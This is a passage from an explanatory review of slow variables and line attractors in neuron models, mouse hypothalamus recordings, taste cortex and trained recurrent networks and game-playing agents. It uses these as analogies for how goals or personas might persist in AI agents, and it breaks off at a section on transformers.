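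The nerve model meets this standard less fully. FitzHugh's w combines two physical variables, and the factor 0.08 was chosen for convenience. Experiments also revealed one of the model's failures. Under a steady current, both the Hodgkin–Huxley equations and their two-variable simplification produce impulses indefinitely, but axons cut from a squid usually stop after a few. FitzHugh inferred that the real axon has a further recovery process, slower than any in the equations, with a time constant of tens of milliseconds. If it built up over several impulses, it could make the resting point stable again and stop the firing. He suggested that the cause might be potassium accumulating just outside the membrane, which Frankenhaeuser and Hodgkin had reported in 1956, but conceded that the squid axons that stopped firing might simply have been in poor condition.

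This inference could be checked because it specified a time scale and a substance to look for. To make a comparable inference about an AI agent, researchers would identify a quantity in its context or memory and estimate how fast that quantity changes before measuring how long the goal or persona lasts.

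## Persistent and switching states in animal brains

Nobody can write down the full equations of an animal's brain, so neuroscientists who suspect a slow variable have to infer it from recordings and then intervene to test it. The moods and drives they study are the closest biological counterpart to an agent's lasting goal. Much of the theory behind this work comes from research on a simpler system, the one that keeps the eyes still.

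### The eye-position integrator

When an animal shifts its gaze, a burst of activity in the brainstem sets how fast the eyes move. A group of neurons called the oculomotor integrator adds up these velocity commands into a position, and its steady firing holds the eyes there, even in the dark. In *How the Brain Keeps the Eyes Still* (1996), Sebastian Seung explained this persistence with a line attractor, a continuous line of steady states, one for each eye position.

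The simplest version has a single activity x, which leaks away with time constant τ and excites itself with strength w:

τ dx/dt = −x + wx + u(t)

Here u is the velocity command. Between commands u is zero, and x decays with the time constant

T = τ/(1 − w)

If w is exactly 1, the feedback cancels the leak and x stays wherever the last command left it. Suppose instead that τ is 0.1 seconds and w is 0.995, so that T is 20 seconds. Weakening the feedback by 1% cuts T to 6.7 seconds. Strengthening it by 1% pushes w above 1, and x then grows without any command, moving the eyes away from the centre. This is called the fine-tuning problem, because almost any change of parameters destroys an exact line attractor. After a small change, the system still has a line along which it drifts slowly. The next section, on small trained networks, gives the mathematical reason.

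According to *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, models of the integrator match the stability of real eyes only if their connection strengths are within 1% of the ideal. Seung argued in *Continuous attractors and oculomotor control* (1998) that the brain must maintain such precision by adjusting its synapses, the connections between neurons. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* suggests that the cerebellum might do this by using visual errors as a training signal. Okamura, Baker and Hirata note in *Monocular eye position specificity in the oculomotor neural integrator* (2011) that experimenters have used visual feedback to make the integrator leaky or unstable, which is evidence that vision can retune it.

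Other remedies make precise tuning less important. Neurons that each have two stable firing levels can hold a position without fine tuning. *Stability of the memory of eye position in a recurrent network* shows with a model that slow synapses also help. In the equation above, raising τ to one second lets w be 0.95 for the same T of 20 seconds, and weakening w by 1% then reduces T only to 16.8 seconds.

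Even on a perfectly tuned line attractor, noise makes the stored position wander, because nothing corrects errors along the line. *Fixational drift is driven by diffusive dynamics in central neural circuitry* attributes the small drifts of the eyes during a steady gaze to this kind of random walk.

The steady firing alone does not identify the circuit. Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014) showed in *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* that many line-attractor models, with different balances of excitation and inhibition, explain the same observations. They therefore perturbed the integrator with optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off.

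### A slow variable for aggression

An aggressive state lasts longer than a held gaze and affects what an animal does next. In male mice, aggression depends on neurons in the VMHvl, a small part of the hypothalamus. Stimulating these neurons triggers attacks, and silencing them blocks attacks. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* describes how these neurons can stay highly active for minutes after an intruder has left the cage. If a second intruder arrives during that time, the resident attacks it sooner than it otherwise would. This dependence of the response on earlier events is called hysteresis.

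Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, looked for a slow variable behind this persistence. They analysed recordings from miniature microscopes that freely moving mice carried on their heads. The microscopes measure calcium, which rises in a neuron when it fires. To these data they fitted a recurrent switching linear dynamical system, which condenses the activity of all the recorded neurons into a few latent variables x. At each time step

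x(next) = A·x(now) + b + noise

The model switches between a few discrete states, each with its own matrix A and constant b. The eigenvalues of A give time constants by the same formula as for Markov chains. At ten frames per second, an eigenvalue of 0.999 corresponds to a time constant of 100 seconds and one of 0.998 to 50 seconds, so an error of 0.001 in the fitted eigenvalue can halve or double the estimate.

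In six mice, the fits needed seven or eight latent variables. In the discrete state that contained most attacks, one variable had a time constant of over 100 seconds, much longer than the others. On a normalised scale, this variable averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed an intruder, 0.66 during dominance mounting and 0.82 during attack. Attacks lasted about five seconds each, but the variable stayed high in the pauses between them. Across 14 mice, those with a longer time constant spent more of their time attacking (r² = 0.77).

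Nair and colleagues measured the time-scale gap with a "line attractor score", the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the longest and second-longest time constants. The score cannot be negative, because the longest time constant is never shorter than the second-longest, so their report that it was above zero in every mouse is only weak evidence. The comparison with the MPOA, another part of the hypothalamus, is more informative. Stimulating neurons there can make males mount, yet the same analysis found fast, rotating activity and scores near zero, which shows that the method does not produce a line attractor from every recording.

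In some sessions, the experimenters removed one intruder and introduced another 30 to 60 seconds later. The new intruder pushed the activity off the line, but the activity soon returned to nearly the same point. Nair and colleagues consider this only suggestive, since a new intruder also brings new smells and sights, and they call for experiments that perturb the neurons directly.

### Could the circuit be a chain?

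The main objection to this work is that a fitted model can get the circuit's mechanism wrong. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated two circuits that integrate an input, a line attractor and a feed-forward chain in which each stage excites only the next. If each stage has a time constant of 0.1 seconds, a pulse takes about 100 seconds to pass through a thousand stages. The chain retains the pulse until it leaves the last stage, even though every eigenvalue of the connection matrix is zero and no single part of the circuit is slow. Such a chain also tolerates imprecise connections better than a line attractor does, which makes it a serious alternative explanation.

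Qian and colleagues then fitted a linear model with five latent variables to recordings of 5% of the neurons in each circuit. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had line attractor scores above 6, meaning that the slowest time constant was more than 64 times the next. The high score was correct for the line attractor but an artefact for the chain. A model with five variables cannot represent the chain's thousand stages, and it can retain information for long only if one variable has an eigenvalue close to 1.

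The analysis of the mouse data could contain the same error. Nair and colleagues chose the smallest number of latent variables that captured 90% of the variance, which favours slow eigenvalues over long chains. A different fitting method might not help if it also compressed the activity of a few neurons into a few variables.

Other studies report related problems. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) calculates that, with very sparse sampling, reconstructed latent dynamics can differ greatly from the true dynamics even if the underlying equations are known. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compared two models fitted to a simulated zebrafish. The unconstrained model relied on recurrent activity within a group of neurons instead of the true input from another group. The other model included a map of which connections existed, without their strengths,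 and this corrected the error. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tried to recover the hidden gating variables of the nerve impulse from current and voltage, and warns that recovering a system's state does not establish its mechanism.

Researchers who run a language model on their own computers can record every activation, so they can avoid the problem of unseen neurons. But compressing those activations into a few variables could make a long chain of computation look like an attractor.

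### Pushing along the line and across it

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, directly perturbed VMHvl neurons in mice. Activating individually chosen neurons requires holding a mouse's head still, which prevents it from fighting. But VMHvl neurons also respond when a mouse watches others fight, and about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow variable did so during both fighting and watching. Vinograd and colleagues therefore recorded neurons while the mouse watched a fight, fitted a model with one slow and one fast variable, then removed the other mice and activated selected neurons with light.

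In eight mice, they activated five neurons that contributed strongly to the slow variable, for two seconds at a time with 20-second pauses. The slow variable rose with each pulse and was still above baseline when the next one came, so the activity climbed in steps until it levelled off after the third pulse. When they instead activated five neurons belonging to the fast variable, the response faded before the next pulse. In a further test, they moved the activity up the line and then pushed it off sideways. It returned to its new position on the line, not the baseline.

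These are the responses we would expect if small pushes were applied to a slow manifold. The model, which was fitted before any stimulation, also predicted well how the responses changed over time. The fighting mice were no longer present, so gradually increasing sensory input could not have produced the steps.

A chain is harder to exclude, because it can also add up pulses for a while and continue undisturbed after an unrelated pulse. Two other findings count against a long chain of fast neurons. The stimulated neurons showed the accumulated activity, whereas neurons at one stage of such a chain would fall silent soon after each pulse. Across mice, the variable decayed more slowly when the slow-variable neurons were more strongly coupled (r² = 0.87), as expected if these neurons sustain each other's firing.

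Simulations by Vinograd and colleagues suggest that the slowness comes from slow synapses. At realistic connection densities, their networks could hold activity for the observed 50 to 200 seconds with a synaptic time constant of about 20 seconds, but not with ordinary fast synapses. Slow synapses also reduce the need for fine tuning. According to the formula from the eye integrator, a τ of 20 seconds requires feedback between 0.6 and 0.9 to produce a T of 50 to 200 seconds, while a τ of 0.1 seconds requires feedback between 0.998 and 0.9995.

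But slow transmission also makes a short chain possible, since five stages of 20 seconds each would last 100 seconds. Stimulating each neuron in a coupled pair to see whether it affects the other would help distinguish a chain from mutual excitation, because influence in a chain runs only one way. The experiments so far show that the hypothalamus itself contributes to the slowness and that the fitted line predicts the effect of perturbing the activity. They make mutual excitation the more likely mechanism, but they don't rule out every feed-forward alternative.

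The stimulation did not visibly change the restrained mice's behavior, so this experiment does not show that moving neural activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive.

### Hormones and neuropeptides

Female mice have a similar slow variable during mating. Liu, Nair and colleagues recorded VMHvl neurons in 15 freely moving females with head-mounted microscopes and fitted the same type of model (*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, 2024). The slowest variable had a mean time constant of 111 seconds, and the next slowest had one of 25 seconds. The slow variable rose over successive bouts of copulation, peaked just before the male ejaculated and then dropped.

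Liu and colleagues tested the persistence of the female's slow variable by interrupting the male. They stimulated his brain optogenetically, which put him into a defensive state and stopped him from mating for one to five minutes. The female's slow variable stayed high during that time. In three females, they also briefly silenced VMHvl neurons. The activity left the line and then returned to the nearest point on it, as a model fitted only to the undisturbed periods predicted.

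Sexual receptivity in mice follows a cycle of four to five days. Liu and colleagues tracked neurons in four females across days and found that the line attractor score averaged 1.9 on receptive days and 0.05 on unreceptive ones. On unreceptive days, activity quickly returned to a single resting point after each contact with the male. Removing the ovaries eliminated the line attractor, and hormone injections restored it. Across 50 trials in hormone-treated females, greater activity in the slow variable correlated with more accepting behaviour (r² = 0.62).

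The comparison between days also bears on the objection by Qian and colleagues. The recordings covered the same neurons on both kinds of day and were fitted with the same method, so partial observation alone cannot explain the difference. The circuit's dynamics must have changed, even if the model describes the mechanism incorrectly. Hormones act here as an even slower variable that determines over days whether the circuit can hold a state for minutes.

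If slow chemical signals sustain the activity, blocking them should shorten the time constant. Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues tested this in male mice in *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling* (2024). They used CRISPR gene editing to disrupt the receptors for two neuropeptides, oxytocin and vasopressin. Disrupting the receptors on both sides of the brain made the mice attack less. For the recordings, they edited only one side, which left behaviour normal, so less fighting could not explain any change in neural activity.

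Nair (2025) reports the measurements in the thesis *The neural computation of internal affective states*. In control mice, the slowest variable had a time constant of about 100 to 120 seconds and the next about 40, for a score of about 1.6. In edited mice, the slowest time constant fell below 50 seconds, the score dropped to nearly zero and a single resting point replaced the line. Activity still rose with each attack but decayed quickly afterwards. Average activity was only slightly lower, and a decoder could still identify the intruder's sex from neural activity. The edit thus removed most of the persistence but left most of the momentary response intact.

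This experiment links the time scale of aggression to a substance, as FitzHugh's slow recovery process did for nerves, and it also changed that time scale. But the loss of the line and the loss of aggression came from different groups of mice, so the evidence for a causal link between them is indirect. All four studies come from the same laboratory. In a later review, *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025) say only that such lines "may" encode the intensity and duration of these states, and they regard the circuit mechanism as an open question.

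### Sequences of states in taste cortex

Some brain activity switches abruptly between states. In *Natural Stimuli Evoke Dynamic Sequences of States in Sensory Cortical Ensembles* (2007), Jones, Fontanini and colleagues recorded small groups of neurons in the taste cortex of awake rats as they tasted sweet, salty, sour and bitter fluids. Each group passed through a sequence of states, each with its own combination of firing rates, and typically stayed in one for hundreds of milliseconds. The states came in a reliable order that depended on the taste, but the timing of the switches varied from trial to trial, so averaging over trials would have made them look like gradual change.

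Researchers find such sequences with a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states must be inferred, here from the neurons' spikes. Each state assigns a firing rate to every neuron. A fitting algorithm starts with guesses for the firing rates and transition probabilities, and uses them to calculate how probable each state is at each moment. It then uses those probabilities to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the guesses barely change.

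Timing a jump between states in a single trial requires recording several neurons at once. Suppose a neuron fires 5 times per second when its group is in state A and 20 times per second when the group is in state B. If the group is in B, a tenth of a second of its spikes typically favours B by odds of only about 3.6 to 1. Ten such neurons that fire independently within each state give odds of about 300,000 to 1, which is enough to time the jump.

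However, a hidden Markov model will divide any recording into states, even one that changes smoothly, and it doesn't explain what ends a state. Miller and Katz (2010), in *Stochastic Transitions between Neural States in Taste Processing and Decision-Making*, reproduced the taste sequences with a simulated network whose states were stable without noise, so random fluctuations triggered the jumps. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2015), in *Dynamics of Multistable States during Ongoing and Evoked Cortical Activity*, found sequences even when the rats were not tasting anything. Their simulated network of tightly connected clusters switched between states in the same way. It also predicted that a taste would reduce the number of firing rates that single neurons adopt, and the recordings confirmed this.

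That success supports the clustered-network explanation, but it doesn't rule out other causes of the jumps. A chain of saddles can produce a reliable order with variable timing, because noise changes how long the network stays near each saddle. A chain of ghosts can do the same if conditions differ between trials.

The lengths of many stays could in principle distinguish noise-driven hopping from ghosts, but the shortest stays are the hardest to detect. If hopping produces exponentially distributed stays with a mean of 300 milliseconds, 15% of them last less than 50 milliseconds, and missing these makes the distribution look less exponential than it is. The standard hidden Markov model introduces the opposite bias because it assumes a constant chance of leaving each state. Turning the noise down would be a more decisive test, but it can't be done in a living brain.

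Experimenters can still test whether a jump affects the animal's behavior. In *Impact of Precisely-Timed Inhibition of Gustatory Cortex on Taste Behavior Depends on Single-Trial Ensemble Dynamics*, Mukherjee, Wachutka and Katz (2019) silenced the taste cortex for half a second while rats tasted a bitter fluid. The silencing delayed the rats' attempts to expel the fluid only if it came before the cortex jumped to the hidden state that normally precedes those attempts.

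Zebrafish alternate between exploring their surroundings and exploiting food nearby, and recordings have revealed a slow variable behind this switching. The Simons Foundation (2022) describes work by Li and Robson in which the activity of certain neurons decayed during exploitation, apparently tracking the time left until the fish resumed exploring. Changes in conditions such as light could also trigger a switch. From the fish's movements alone, the system would appear to jump irregularly between two states. If the decaying activity does time the switch, its current level predicts how much longer the fish will keep exploiting, which would be impossible if the switches were simple jumps driven by noise.

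## Small recurrent networks trained to remember

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time. Between steps it keeps only its recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates and carries forward. If h is this state and x is the current input, one step is

h(next) = F(h, x)

Training adjusts the connection weights inside F until the network gives the right outputs. It doesn't specify how the network should remember anything, so researchers have to work out the mechanism afterwards, as they do with brains. But here they know F exactly and can start the network from any state.

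### Searching for slow points

David Sussillo and Omri Barak introduced the standard method in 2013. Hold the input fixed, write f(h) = F(h, x) − h for the change in the state during one step, and define

q(h) = ½|f(h)|²

The quantity q is half the squared speed of the network's state, h. It is zero at a resting point and small wherever the network moves slowly. Starting from some state, a computer adjusts h to reduce q, with the weights fixed, until q reaches a minimum. Running the network forwards would lead only to attractors, but this search also finds resting points that repel nearby states, because q is zero there too.

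For the ghost equation, dx/dt = μ + x², the search minimizes q = ½(μ + x²)². When μ = −0.01, q has two minima, at x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, and is zero at both, so both are resting points. When μ = 0.01, the only minimum is at x = 0, where q is 0.00005. A minimum where q is above zero therefore marks a slow region with no resting point.

Since q usually has many minima, which ones a search finds depends on where it starts. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) started from 10,000 states that its networks had visited while classifying texts, which keeps the search close to the states the networks use.

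The next step is to linearise, which means computing how a small change in h near the slow point alters the state one step later. Each eigenvalue of this linear approximation is the factor by which a small change in one direction grows or shrinks per step, so a factor just below 1 marks a slow direction. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) interprets the slow directions as those along which a network can add up its inputs and hold the result.

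According to the survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), the method has revealed simple, low-dimensional mechanisms in networks that store bits, generate sine waves or make decisions that depend on context. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) found line attractors in networks that classify reviews. One of these networks was an LSTM, which has gates that control how much of its memory survives each step.

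A collection of slow points does not by itself make a slow manifold. Ságodi and colleagues point out that the search defines slowness at each point separately, while normal hyperbolicity requires a time-scale gap along the whole manifold.

### Four mechanisms for one task

Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks of 1,000 units each on the same task. Each network received two noisy signals in turn, each representing a handwritten 0 or 1, and had to report the sum of the two digits. Each signal lasted 100 steps, followed by a 50-step delay. Training required certain weighted sums of the units' activity to stay constant during the delays, but let individual units' activity vary.

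To see how a network held the first digit, Ghazizadeh and Ching stopped the trial at the end of the delay and let the network run on without input for ten times the length of a trial. They found four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Networks | Behaviour when left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 (46%) | stays at a resting point that represents the digit |
| Indirect fixed point | 534 (35%) | moves to a resting point that is the same for every digit |
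| Limit cycle | 182 (12%) | approaches a repeating loop |
| Mixed | 105 (7%) | approaches a resting point or a loop, depending on the signal |

The indirect networks are the ones that Ghazizadeh and Ching describe as using slow manifolds. Their activity moves slowly towards the shared resting point, and the memory lasts only while the activity is still moving. This resembles the earlier example, in which y stayed near 1 for a long time before decaying to zero.

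Direct networks still gave correct answers when the delay was five times as long as in training, while indirect networks coped with up to twice the original delay, then gradually lost the digit. However, moderate noise in the first signal pushed direct networks into the basin of the wrong resting point, and their performance collapsed. Indirect networks, which have no competing resting points, tolerated much more noise. An attractor can therefore be the less reliable form of memory if the noise arrives while the network is still taking in what it has to remember.

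The evidence that the indirect networks have a slow manifold in the strict sense is weaker. In the example that Ghazizadeh and Ching analysed, many eigenvalues were close to zero, which indicates many slow directions but no clear gap between a few slow ones and the rest. They also found stronger connections between units whose activity peaked at similar times, which they compare to a daisy chain. This resembles the feed-forward chain that Qian and colleagues proposed as an alternative to line attractors in the brain. Ságodi and colleagues exclude effectively feed-forward networks from their theory because it requires a smooth, nearly one-to-one relation between patterns of activity and remembered values.

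*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* reports that networks trained on the same task converge on equivalent dynamics, but here the dynamics depended heavily on the settings before training. Strong random feedback connections favoured direct fixed points, while weak ones produced only indirect networks and limit cycles. The task alone is therefore not enough to predict how a network will remember.

### Memory on a ring

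Ságodi and colleagues began with the fine-tuning problem and asked what remains of a line attractor after a small change to its equations. One of their examples has two units:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊

The brackets set negative values to zero. While both brackets are positive, the sum x₁ + x₂ returns to 1 with an eigenvalue of −2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ does not change. Every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 is therefore a resting point, and the difference can store a graded quantity.

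If the coupling is 1% weaker, the brackets contain 1 − 0.99x₂ and 1 − 0.99x₁. The eigenvalue for the sum becomes −1.99, and the one for the difference becomes −0.01. A single resting point, where x₁ equals x₂, replaces the line of resting points. The state still reaches a line with a time constant of half a unit, but then drifts along it toward that point with a time constant of 100. If the coupling is 1% too strong, the difference grows just as slowly until the state settles at one end of the line.

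Fenichel's theorem guarantees the same outcome for any bounded, normally hyperbolic continuous attractor, because the exact attractor is the case ε = 0 and a small change to the equations only makes ε positive. The fine-tuning problem is therefore real for memories that must last forever, but much less serious for memories needed only for a limited time.

To find out whether training leads to such manifolds, Ságodi and colleagues trained networks on two tasks that require remembering an angle. In the first, the network received a changing angular velocity for 256 steps and had to keep track of the resulting direction. In the second, it received the position of a target on a circle and had to indicate that position after a delay of 50 to 400 steps. They used LSTMs, GRUs (a simpler gated design than LSTMs), and plain ("vanilla") networks with three kinds of unit. They trained ten copies of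 each kind of network at each of three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units, or half as many for LSTMs), adding random noise to the state during training.

They then ran each trained network without noise for 16 times the length of the task. From each run, they kept the states where the speed had fallen below a thousandth of its maximum and fitted a closed curve through them. Most networks that had learned the task well had a ring-shaped slow manifold, usually with stable resting points and saddles alternating around it. In a rarer solution, the activity kept circling while the stored angle hardly changed.

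Ságodi and colleagues tested for a time-scale gap by computing the eigenvalues at points around the ring, and plotted the results for two example networks. In both, the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around zero, and the second largest lies clearly below it. Nearby states therefore move toward the ring much faster than they move along it. The researchers did not report a single figure for the gap across all networks, so the plots are more direct evidence of normal hyperbolicity in the two examples than in the whole collection.

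The speed along the ring limits how quickly the memory can deteriorate. No point can travel further than its highest speed multiplied by the time, so

average error after time t ≤ t × maximum speed on the ring

For example, if the angle drifts by at most 0.001 radians per step, the average error after 256 steps cannot exceed 0.256 radians, or about 15 degrees. The measured errors at 256 steps stayed within this bound. The maximum drift speed also measures how far the network is from an exact continuous attractor, because subtracting the drift from its equations would turn every point on the ring into a resting point.

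After a long time the bound becomes useless, since no two angles differ by more than 180 degrees. The error then depends on where the drift ends. Suppose two networks drift equally slowly, but one has eight evenly spaced stable points and the other has two. With eight, the angle can move by at most 22.5 degrees before it reaches a stable point, and the average error levels off at about 11 degrees. With two, the angle can move by up to 90 degrees, and the average error rises to 45. If the ring has no stable points, the angle keeps moving and the error can reach 180 degrees. Networks that were equally accurate at 256 steps did later differ in this way, and their eventual average error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of stable points.

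The theory predicted, from the flow along the ring, which networks would forget most after 256 steps. Accuracy at 256 steps did not predict this.

### How a network learns to wait

A slow region can also affect how a network learns. Training often makes little progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeds. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, explain one form of this abrupt learning with the equation for the ghost:

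dκ/dt = r + κ²

κ summarises the state of the network, and r is the only quantity that training can change. The task is to output 0 until time T and 1 from then until 2T. κ starts at zero, in the middle of the ghost, and the output switches when κ escapes. Because κ covers only the second half of the passage, the escape takes π/(2√r), half the time given earlier for the whole passage. The right value is therefore r* = π²/(4T²), or about 0.00025 for T = 100.

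The loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, is the total time the output is wrong. If r is greater than r*/4, the loss is the difference between T and the escape time. Below r*/4, the output never switches within the trial, and the loss is always T.

Gradient descent repeatedly changes r by the slope of the loss times a number called the learning rate. Dinc and colleagues started at r = 10r*, where the slope is about 32 times smaller than at r*. With T = 100 and a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the formula implies that the first 1,270 or so updates only halve r and reduce the loss from 68 to 55. The next 270 bring the loss almost to zero. In their simulation, the loss dropped at around update 1,500. Because r stays positive throughout, no bifurcation occurs.

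The steep slope that speeds up the final stage can also make an update at r* so large that r falls below r*/4, where the slope is zero and learning stops. Dinc and colleagues call this region the no-learning zone. A single update from r* can reach it once the learning rate rises to 3π⁴/(32T⁵), or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for T = 100. When they rescaled the loss to an average over time, the limit became proportional to 1/T⁴, so doubling the delay requires a learning rate 16 times smaller.

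They first checked these predictions in networks of 100 units, with connections restricted so that one variable described the dynamics. These networks formed ghosts as the loss fell. With a higher learning rate, one network passed through a saddle-node bifurcation and became stuck, which shows that the parent bifurcation Koch and Nandan require of a ghost was nearby.

The results were more complicated in full-rank networks, whose connections have no such restriction. Dinc and colleagues searched for minima of q in two of them. The first had to wait 50 milliseconds, five times the time constant of a single unit, before reporting which of two cues it had received. It developed ghosts with one eigenvalue near zero and all others negative, as the reduced model requires. However, the sharpest drop in its loss came before the ghosts developed, when two new resting points appeared. Its ghost delayed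 the response to only one cue. For the other, the activity took a curved path instead. The second network had to compare two cues and combined a ghost with several resting points. These examples show that full-rank networks can use ghosts, but not that ghosts usually cause their abrupt learning.

The failures provide stronger support. Full-rank networks also stopped learning above a critical learning rate, although in the delayed-switch task it was nearly a hundred times higher than for the restricted networks. In a stuck network that Dinc and colleagues examined, most units had not saturated. Saturation, where a unit's activity is so close to its limit that it barely responds to changes, is the usual explanation for vanishing slopes. In the researchers' model, the slope vanishes because the output is confidently wrong, so making the output less confident should restore a usable slope. They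 tried this on 48 restricted networks that had become stuck, and the networks started learning again. The same change improved the average accuracy of full-rank networks, though reducing confidence too much prevented sustained learning.

### What makes these networks easy to analyse

These tasks require the network to remember only an angle, two angles, or one of a few cues, and the researchers knew in advance what it had to remember. Ságodi and colleagues, for example, used the circle of correct outputs to locate the ring among the slow states. Researchers have not agreed on which quantities the slow variables should represent for a persona.

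The fixed size of the recurrent state also matters. The same function F updates the same components at every step, so a resting point has a clear meaning. If the state gained components over time, F(h, x) − h would be undefined.

The input must also stay constant, or nearly so, because q depends on x as well as h. Each new input changes the equations and can move or remove the slow points. Both sentiment studies set the input to zero during the search, although their networks normally read a new word at every step. The slow points therefore describe what the network would do if the text stopped. This is informative if each word moves the state only slightly, but could mislead if words change the dynamics substantially.

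Noise during training makes the ring attract nearby states. If the network did not correct random displacements away from the ring, they would accumulate and spoil the output, so training selects for networks that correct them quickly. Displacements along the ring are harder to correct, because the network cannot distinguish a displaced angle from a different remembered angle. Ságodi and colleagues attribute the clear gap between fast and slow time scales in their networks to this noise. A network trained without it may have slow states that do not attract nearby states.

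The training method can also change the mechanism. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained networks to judge one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. Some networks learned from correct answers, and others learned by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives rewards. In networks trained on correct answers, activity nearly always settled at a resting point while a signal lasted. In networks trained by reward, activity often settled into an oscillation that never exactly repeated, especially when the signal was ambiguous, though these networks still stored the final decision in one of two stable resting points. Developers often train agents by reward, so results from networks trained on correct answers may not apply to those agents.

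### Agents that navigate and play games

Recurrent agents are a closer comparison, because their actions change what they see next. Several studies have found a position, a plan or a task represented in their recurrent state, but none of those discussed here shows a slow manifold that holds a goal.

*Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (Xu and Barak, 2020) is the study closest to the slow-manifold picture. Its agent had to find a reward in a square arena of 15 by 15 cells while seeing only the eight cells around it. Xu and Barak first trained the connections of the agent's 512-unit network to track either its position or the last wall it had touched. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust only the output weights. In networks trained to track position, the slow points formed a smooth surface of positions. Networks trained to track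 walls had four separate slow points, one for each wall. A network without the preliminary training had no clear slow points. In the basic task, however, an external signal indicated which of two places held the reward, so the slow surface stored the agent's position rather than its goal.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. It requires planning because a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied DRC, a recurrent agent that learned the game from rewards without receiving a model of its rules, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They decoded plans from the agent's internal activity and showed that these plans influenced its actions. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion about a DRC agent with 1.29 million parameters, which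 refined its plan with each internal iteration.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) located the plan more precisely. The agent's recurrent state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the game board. In 59 of them, high activity at a square represents a future move, such as "push the box right from here". Some channels represent moves more than ten steps ahead, including moves that have to wait until another box has passed through the same square.

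To test whether the agent relied on this memory, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels. Changing the activity in the channels that represent box moves made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86% of cases. The decoded plan therefore influences what the agent does.

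Its persistence seems to depend on repeated feedback between channels. Replacing the carried-over values of the hidden state, which feeds back through the recurrent connections, with their average left the agent unable to solve any puzzle. Doing the same to the cell state reduced performance by only 21%, even though the cell state of an LSTM-type network such as DRC can preserve values from one step to the next and would be an obvious place to look for a slow variable. Taufeeque and colleagues also made the connections that extend a path from one square to the next 1.4 times as strong. The agent could then sustain longer paths and solve a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained on 10-by-10 boards.

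This resembles the eye-position integrator, in which stronger feedback makes a memory last longer. But showing that the agent has a slow manifold would also require evidence that other disturbances fade much faster than changes to the plan. The agent itself alters its plan as it plays, deleting each move after carrying it out, and it sees the whole board, including the targets, at every step. The recurrent state preserves a plan for pushing boxes onto the targets, but the goal itself is built into weights that stay fixed during play, so it cannot drift within a game.

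*HRM-Agent* (2025) reports related evidence from mazes with doors that open and close. At each move, the agent's recurrent state updates repeatedly until it converges. It converged faster when it started from its values at the previous move, and it changed more before converging if the maze had changed. These results are consistent with the agent storing a path, then reusing and correcting it, but they show fast convergence more than slow drift.

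In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent returns to its previous state after a disturbance. They trained several kinds of recurrent network on mazes and simple video games. Each agent played the same level repeatedly and kept its memory when the level restarted. After a few attempts, the agent had worked out the level, and its recurrent state began to trace the same closed loop on every attempt. When the researchers disturbed either the recurrent state or the agent's position in the game, both soon returned to the loop.

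They also compared pairs of runs that differed by a tiny disturbance, over 1,000 steps. On average, the difference shrank in trained agents and grew in untrained networks. A push along a slow manifold would hardly shrink, so the quick recovery suggests an ordinary attractor. Different loops corresponded to different behaviours, and such an agent should keep to its behaviour until something pushes it out of its loop. Part of this stability comes from the game, however, because each restart brings back the same sequence of observations. Li and colleagues argue that this regular forcing pulls the recurrent state into a loop.

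A small change to Xu and Barak's experiment would test directly for a remembered goal. The experimenters could show the agent the signal for the reward's location only at the start of each trial, train the recurrent connections to retain it, and search for slow points again. With two possible locations, the network would probably store each at its own resting point, as it did with the four walls. If the reward could lie anywhere along one wall, training would favor a slow manifold of goals, and the speed along that manifold would predict how far the agent's target drifts before the agent arrives.

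## How a language model carries state from one step to the next

The recurrent networks described so far keep a fixed number of values and overwrite them at each step. Most language-model agents run on transformers, which keep a growing record of all their input and output. Some run on state-space models such as Mamba, which have a fixed-size recurrent state, but their input controls how fast that state changes. Both designs make slow-manifold theory harder to apply.

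### A state that grows with the text

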